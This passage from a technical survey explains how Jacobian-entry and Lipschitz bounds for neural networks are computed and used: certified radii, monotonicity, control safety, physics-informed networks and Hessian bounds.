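Linear propagation does better here. It finds the exact output range, 0 to 0.5, if it chooses the slope of the lower line separately for each neuron it bounds. That range implies that neither layer 2 neuron of the second copy is ever positive, so the bound is 0. Greater depth therefore does not have to loosen a bound, but any looseness in an early layer's bounds affects every layer after it.

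In wide layers, each step can loosen the bound much more. In the CIFAR-10 networks, an entry of the partial product is a sum of up to 288 terms at each convolutional layer after the first. If these terms have equal size and random signs, their sum is typically about √288, or 17, times the size of one term. A bound that lets every term take its worst value independently can reach 288 times that size. The bound can therefore be too large by a factor of about 17 after one layer and 288 after two. The two additional layers multiplied the bound from RecurJac's relaxation by 158 and the one from linear propagation by 56. These factors are roughly the same order of magnitude as the estimate, though part of the increase may come from growth in the true local Lipschitz constant.

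### Training for fewer unstable neurons

The number of unstable neurons depends on the weights as well as the architecture. Shi and colleagues trained their image networks for 30 epochs with a standard optimiser and no tuning, and did nothing to encourage stable neurons. Their results therefore describe ordinary networks, which are the hard case.

Training can change this considerably. Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU and reward neurons for staying constant, which let them delete more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices when computing a local bound. Fewer unstable neurons might also explain why adversarial training narrowed the gap between Fast-Lip and Fast-Lin, although Weng and colleagues did not report how many neurons were unstable. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* more directly replaces some activations with linear functions. A linear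 function has the same slope at every input, so the replaced neurons add no uncertainty to the Jacobian over any region.

Training against the linear-propagation bound itself would be slow. At 30 seconds per image, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 17 days on one GPU. Shi and colleagues leave such training to future work.

### Why Euclidean bounds come out worse

All the bounds in the two tables are for the ℓ∞ norm, which favours methods that bound the Jacobian entry by entry, because it uses row sums that ignore the signs of the entries. But the Euclidean norm depends on those signs. For example, an m × m matrix with orthogonal rows and entries of ±1 has Euclidean norm √m, while the matrix of its absolute values has norm m. A Euclidean bound computed from M, the matrix of largest absolute values, can therefore be too large by a factor of √m even when the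 bound on every entry is exact.

Part of this loss is avoidable. If C holds the midpoint of each entry's range and R holds half its width, then

‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖C‖₂ + ‖R‖₂.

The bound still uses the signs of the entries in C, so only the uncertain part of the Jacobian makes it looser. This helps little when most of the Jacobian is uncertain.

If a network has one output, its Jacobian has a single row and the signs of the entries don't affect the norm, but bounding the Euclidean norm from bounds on the entries is still harder than bounding the ℓ∞ constant. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has gradient (p, 1 − p), with p between 0 and 1. RecurJac gets the exact ℓ∞ constant because the sum of the entries is linear. The Euclidean length, √(p² + (1 − p)²), is nonlinear, and bounding each entry by 1 gives √2, although the true maximum is 1.

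For a single output, any ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound is also a valid Euclidean bound, because the gradient's Euclidean length never exceeds the sum of its absolute entries. But if the gradient is spread evenly over the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, the converted bound is about 55 times too large. Shi and colleagues restrict their method to the ℓ∞ norm and warn that Euclidean bounds may be significantly looser.

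### Rounding errors

The proofs behind all these methods assume exact arithmetic, but the programs use floating-point numbers. The 2022 results probably come from single precision, since the printed averages are all consistent with it. For example, 365,293,440 is a multiple of 32, the spacing between single-precision numbers of that size.

Each single-precision operation has a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the longest sum has 18,432 terms, so its rounding error can reach roughly 0.1% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. An error of that size in the final norm hardly matters when the bound itself may be many times too large.

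A tiny rounding error in a pre-activation bound can make the Jacobian bound unsound. Suppose the true upper limit of a neuron is 0.00000001 and the program computes −0.00000001. The program then treats the neuron as always off and sets its derivative to 0, although some inputs turn it on. The Jacobian bound omits the neuron's whole contribution, however large its weights are, and may fall below the true constant. This can happen even though the neuron has only a tiny effect on the network's output, because its value never exceeds 0.00000001. To prevent this, a program can round every limit outward, as ReluVal does, or treat any neuron with a limit very close to zero as unstable. DeepJ showed that protection against rounding can add computing time while loosening the bound very little.

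A correct Lipschitz bound holds for the network in exact arithmetic, but the program that runs the network can exceed it because of rounding. For example, the function x + 9.5 has Lipschitz constant 1. In single precision, neighbouring inputs just above 0.5 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, but neighbouring outputs near 10 are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so one step in the input can change the output by 16 times as much. The extra change is never larger than the rounding error, so a certificate should leave a small allowance for it in the margin.

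### Work since 2022

Splittgerber (February 2026) still lists the method of Shi and colleagues among the scalable approximations. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (October 2025) is a newer option for local constants in the Euclidean norm. It replaces one large semidefinite program with a sequence of small ones, so the computation grows linearly with depth. One variant has a closed-form solution for each step and needs no solver. As the region shrinks, its bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. The method covers feedforward networks and uses the Euclidean norm, so its results do not directly update the ℓ∞ figures above.

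Jacobian bounds can in principle handle residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input. If B is the Jacobian of the block's own layers, the Jacobian of the whole block is I + B, where I is the identity matrix, and the addition needs no relaxation. The auto_LiRPA software already handles part of the task, bounding the output, and its documentation includes ResNet18, ResNeXt and DenseNet among its example models for certified training, which relies on these bounds. Depth is the harder problem because the bounds for the blocks are multiplied together. If the Jacobian of each block's own layers has norm at most 0.5, the bound for 16 blocks is 1.5¹⁶, or about 657. If the norm is at most 2, the bound is 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. Shi and colleagues report that residual networks with tens of convolutional layers, trained on the large image collection ImageNet, are still too difficult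 for their method.

Transformers need a different treatment because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The simplest such product, x², has derivative 2x, so it has no finite global Lipschitz constant, although its local constant on [−1, 1] is 2. For networks with such products, a local bound may be the only finite one. Their Jacobians contain neuron values as well as activation slopes, so the uncertainty is no longer only in diagonal matrices with entries between 0 and 1, and it grows with the size of the neuron values.

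Problems with few inputs, such as those in control, are easier because a verifier can split the input region into many small boxes. A method whose bound is too loose to be useful over the whole region may be nearly exact on each box. α,β-CROWN, which now accepts conditions containing Jacobians, is one verifier that can do this.

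## What bounds on each Jacobian entry can prove

The most common use of a local Lipschitz bound is to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's decision. Bounds on each entry of the Jacobian can prove other properties, such as that an output always rises with a particular input coordinate.

### The certified radius at one input

Fast-Lip certifies a radius by dividing the margin between two class scores by a Lipschitz bound on that margin. For the general rule, suppose a classifier assigns class c to the input x₀. For every other class j, let g_j = f_c − f_j be the margin, and let L_j bound its Lipschitz constant over the ball of radius R around x₀. As Zhang and colleagues state it, the class stays the same for every change smaller than

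min(R, g_j(x₀) / L_j), taking the smallest value over all classes j.

The certified radius cannot exceed R, but increasing R raises L_j and so lowers the ratio.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives class A the fixed score 0.4 and class B the output of the example network, f(x) = max(0, |x| − 0.5). At x₀ = 0 class A leads by 0.4, and class B overtakes it when |x| exceeds 0.9. On [−R, R] the local constant is 0 for R up to 0.5 and 1 for R between 0.5 and 2. The certified radius is therefore 0.3 for R = 0.3, 0.5 for R = 0.5, and 0.4 for R = 0.6. The best single region certifies 0.5, a little over half of the true radius of 0.9.

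### Integrating over growing regions

A single region charges the whole journey from x₀ at the rate of the steepest part of the ball. But an input that moves away from x₀ first passes through smaller balls, where the constant may be lower. If L(t) is the local constant on the ball of radius t, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for every x within R of x₀,

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ ∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt ≤ L(R) · R.

We can see why by cutting the segment from x₀ to x into n equal pieces. Piece i lies inside the ball of radius iR/n, so the output changes by at most L(iR/n) · R/n along it. The sum of these bounds limits the total change for any n and approaches the integral as n grows. The certified radius is the largest R for which the integral stays below the margin.

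In the example the integral is 0 up to R = 0.5 and then grows at rate 1, so it reaches 0.4 at R = 0.9, the true radius. Two pieces are enough to certify 0.8, and 30 pieces certify 0.88. The result also depends on the method that bounds L(t):

| Method | Bound on L(t) for t between 0.5 and 1 | Best single region | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear propagation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| RecurJac | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
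| Fast-Lip, from the output | 3 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Product bound | 6 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The product bound gains nothing because it is the same for every region.

The refinement holds only for changes measured from x₀. For two other inputs in the ball, the bound on the difference in output is still L(R) times their distance. The refinement also multiplies the computing time by the number of pieces. RecurJac needed 10.5 seconds per bound on its largest CIFAR-10 network, so 30 pieces would take more than five minutes for one image and one competing class.

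### The test on adversarially trained networks

Zhang and colleagues used 30 pieces to certify MNIST classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer. They trained some normally and others on adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 0.3. The table gives the average certified ℓ∞ radius over 100 images. The runner-up is the class with the second-highest score, and the least likely class is the one with the lowest score.

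| Network | Training | Method | Runner-up | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Normal | RecurJac | 0.02256 | 0.02870 | 0.03205 |
| 3 layers | Normal | Fast-Lip | 0.01802 | 0.02374 | 0.02720 |
| 3 layers | Adversarial | RecurJac | 0.11573 | 0.13753 | 0.16153 |
| 3 layers | Adversarial | Fast-Lip | 0.09639 | 0.11753 | 0.14067 |
| 4 layers | Normal | RecurJac | 0.02104 | 0.02399 | 0.02519 |
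| 4 layers | Normal | Fast-Lip | 0.01602 | 0.01882 | 0.02018 |
| 4 layers | Adversarial | RecurJac | 0.07350 | 0.08603 | 0.09863 |
| 4 layers | Adversarial | Fast-Lip | 0.04232 | 0.05267 | 0.06417 |

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.11573 is about 30 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Adversarial training made RecurJac's runner-up radius about five times as large with three layers and 3.5 times as large with four. On the adversarially trained networks, the runner-up radius was smaller with four layers than with three, by 36% for RecurJac and 56% for Fast-Lip.

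Zhang and colleagues take the larger radii as a sign that adversarial training is an effective defence. The certificates only partly support this, since even the largest average radius is about half of the 0.3 targeted in training. The test also does not measure what the integral contributes, because Zhang and colleagues report no radii without it and do not say whether Fast-Lip used it too.

If the only goal is to certify a class, bounding the Jacobian may be an unnecessary step. Fast-Lin bounds the scores directly and certified much larger ℓ∞ radii than Fast-Lip on deep networks. Bounding the Jacobian makes more sense when the property to be proved is itself about derivatives.

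### Fixed signs and monotonicity

The example network never decreases on [0, 1], but it decreases on part of [−1, 1]. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 on both intervals, so the constant alone cannot show the difference.

If the lower bound on J[j, k] is at least zero over a convex region, output j never falls when input k rises and the other inputs stay fixed. If the lower bound is above zero, output j strictly rises.

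Monotonicity is often a requirement for models that make decisions about people. Shi and colleagues tested for it with the Adult dataset, where a network predicts from personal data whether someone has a high income. They trained a four-layer network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer and took the first 100 people in the test set. For each person they let one feature range from its minimum to its maximum in the dataset, held the others fixed, and bounded the derivative of the high-income output. The table shows the share of people for whom each method proved that the output rises throughout:

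| Feature | RecurJac | Linear propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |
| Education level | 55% | 58% |
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |

Neither method proved a decrease for anyone.

For the remaining people, the output may decrease somewhere, or the bounds may be too loose to show that it never does. The low percentages therefore do not establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the model learned little monotonicity for capital gain and loss. Evaluating the derivative at many points would help, since a single negative value shows that the output is not monotonically increasing. The criterion also requires a lower bound strictly above zero, so it rejects a function with a flat stretch, such as the example network on [0, 1].

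Splitting the input range might settle many of the open cases. Only one input varies, so a verifier can divide that input's range into a thousand short intervals and check the sign on each with modest computation. The experiment did not include splitting.

Each proof applies only to one person's values for the other features. Proving that longer hours never lower the prediction for anyone would require a region that includes every combination of feature values, which would make the bounds far looser.

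### Regions without stationary points

A stationary point is an input where the whole gradient is zero, such as a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle point. If the bounds on one entry of the gradient exclude zero, the region contains no stationary point. The bounds also rule out a local minimum or maximum at a kink, because the Clarke Jacobian there would contain zero. Any minimum of the output over the region must therefore lie on the region's boundary.

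Zhang and colleagues measured how far this guarantee extends around an image. They trained MNIST networks with 2 to 10 layers, 20 neurons per hidden layer and leaky ReLUs of slope 0.3. All reached at least 96% accuracy. For 500 images of a handwritten 1 that every network classified correctly, they bounded the gradient of the score for class 1 and recorded the largest radius at which at least one entry could not be zero.

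With two layers the radius was infinite, so the score has no stationary point anywhere. This can happen because each Jacobian entry of a two-layer network is a sum of path weights multiplied by derivatives between 0.3 and 1. If the positive path weights for some pixel add up to 10 and the negative ones to −2, the entry is at least 0.3 · 10 − 2 = 1 under every activation pattern. One such pixel out of 784 is enough to keep the gradient nonzero. For a plain ReLU network, the bounds could not rule out stationary points over all inputs if every neuron can be off at once, because the gradient is then zero.

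The average radius shrank steadily as the networks got deeper. Zhang and colleagues infer that the smallest adversarial change is harder to find in deeper networks, because a search may get stuck at a stationary point. But the radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest stationary point, and RecurJac's bounds loosen with depth, which would shrink the radius even if the stationary points stayed equally far away.

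### Safety conditions in control

A control barrier function h defines the safe states of a system as those where h is at least zero. To prove that the system stays safe, a verifier must show that h does not decrease when the state reaches the edge of the safe set. If the state x moves with velocity v(x), h changes at the rate ∇h(x) · v(x), so when h is a neural network, the condition involves the network's Jacobian. In a system with a controller, v also depends on the control input, and the condition must hold for at least one permitted input.

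The example network can play this role. Let the state x move towards zero with velocity −x, and let h = 0.25 − f(x), which marks |x| ≤ 0.75 as safe. Then h changes at the rate J · x. Over [−1, 1], both J and x range from −1 to 1, so the product could have either sign. On [0, 1], both lie between 0 and 1, and on [−1, 0], both lie between −1 and 0. The product is therefore never negative on either half, so h never falls and the state cannot leave the safe set.

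A Lipschitz constant could not replace the entry bounds here, because it only limits how fast h can rise or fall, to a rate of at most 1.

The proof required a split because the signs of J and x change together. Linear bounds on the Jacobian, as in the 2025 method for neural control barrier functions, can capture part of this relationship without a split.

### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation, for example the concentration of a pollutant at a given time and place. Training pushes down the residual, which is the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the residual of a network u(t, x) is

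∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) · ∂²u/∂x².

Developers usually check such networks at a finite set of points. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, show that this can miss large residuals. For a published network that models the transport of contaminants in groundwater, the largest residual was 0.0011 at 10,000 random points and 21.09 at a million, about 19,000 times as large. Both figures come from sampling, so the true maximum may be higher.

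Their method, ∂-CROWN, bounds the residual over the whole domain. It also bounds the network's error in the initial and boundary conditions. The calculation has four stages:

1. Use linear bound propagation to bound every pre-activation by linear functions of the network's inputs.
2. Bound the first derivatives, starting from the input. Each layer multiplies the previous derivatives by the weights and then by σ′, which the method encloses between two lines.
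3. Bound the second derivatives with the product rule. If z is a neuron's pre-activation, the second derivative of its output is σ″(z) · (∂z/∂x)² + σ′(z) · ∂²z/∂x².
4. Combine the results into linear bounds on the residual, including products such as u · ∂u/∂x.

Stages 2 and 3 reuse the linear functions from stage 1 instead of propagating back through the forward network each time. Eiras and colleagues report that the computation for the derivatives then grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically.

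Linear functions matter here because the terms of the residual can each be large but sum to nearly zero, and bounding each term with its own interval would not capture that cancellation.

A small residual does not by itself prove that the network is close to the true solution. Eiras and colleagues note that no general method bounds the distance between the two for every differential equation, and they study empirically how that distance relates to the residual.

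### Bounds on second derivatives

The Hessian of a function with one output is the matrix of its second derivatives, and it describes how fast the gradient changes. For a network with one hidden layer, it is

H = Σ v_r · σ″(z_r) · w_r w_rᵀ, summed over the hidden neurons r,

where w_r holds a neuron's input weights and v_r is its output weight. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, bound this sum with a sign rule much like Fast-Lip's. For the upper bound, they use the largest value of σ″ in the region where v_r is positive and the smallest where it is negative.

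For deeper networks they bound only the Euclidean norm of H. Each hidden layer contributes at most the product of two numbers:

- the square of the Lipschitz constant from the input to that layer's pre-activations
- the largest product, over the layer's neurons, of |σ″| and the size of the output's derivative with respect to that neuron's value

Bounds on second derivatives are therefore built from bounds on first derivatives. Sharifi and Fazlyab compute the first-derivative bounds with local LipLT, which does not bound Jacobian entries separately. They write each activation as the sum of a remainder and a linear function whose slope is half the activation's largest slope. Weights can then cancel along the linear paths. In the example network, with slopes between 0 and 1 and row-sum norms, local LipLT gives a Lipschitz bound of 3, compared with 6 for the product bound.

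#### From curvature to output bounds

Let G be the length of the gradient at x₀ and λ a bound on the norm of H over a Euclidean ball of radius ε. A Taylor expansion then gives

f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + Gε + λε²/2 for every x in the ball.

The integral refinement gives the same formula. The gradient's length at distance t from x₀ is at most G + λt, and integrating this from 0 to ε gives Gε + λε²/2. For a fixed Lipschitz bound L, this Taylor bound is no larger than Lε when ε is at most 2(L − G)/λ.

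Sharifi and Fazlyab used both the Lipschitz and Hessian bounds in a branch-and-bound search that encloses the states a controlled system can reach. In one test, a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons steered a simulated quadrotor with six state variables around two obstacles. With Lipschitz bounds alone, the search needed 4.89 million branches. Adding the Hessian bound cut this to 0.93 million, but each branch took about three times as long, so the running time fell by 43%.

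In their comparison on the same problem, the choice of Lipschitz method strongly affected the search, which took 1.67 million branches with product bounds, 0.93 million with local LipLT and 0.46 million with LipSDP. With LipSDP, the search finished in about a quarter of the time it took with product bounds, even though LipSDP itself is the slowest of the three methods.

Hessian bounds of this kind require smooth activations. The example network's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its kinks, so ignoring the kinks would give λ = 0. The Taylor bound at x₀ = 0 would then imply that the output stays at 0, but it reaches 0.5 at x = 1.

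#### How stable an explanation is

Shi and colleagues list explanation as one use of Lipschitz constants. Many explanations of image classifiers highlight the pixels with the largest gradient entries, but these highlights are of little use if a tiny change to the image changes them completely. For a smooth network, a Hessian bound of λ directly limits how much the gradient can change. Within a ball of radius ε around the image, the gradient moves by at most λε in Euclidean length.

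Entry bounds can also prove that a ranking is stable, even for ReLU networks. If one entry is at least 2 in absolute value throughout the region and another is at most 1, the first entry's pixel always ranks higher. A proof can still be possible when the ranges overlap. In the two-input network with gradient (p + q, p − q), the entries range from 0 to 2 and from −1 to 1. Their difference, 2q, and their sum, 2p, are never negative, so the first entry is always at least as large in absolute value as the second. The sum and difference are linear in the Jacobian's entries, so RecurJac or linear propagation can bound them just as they bound a single entry.
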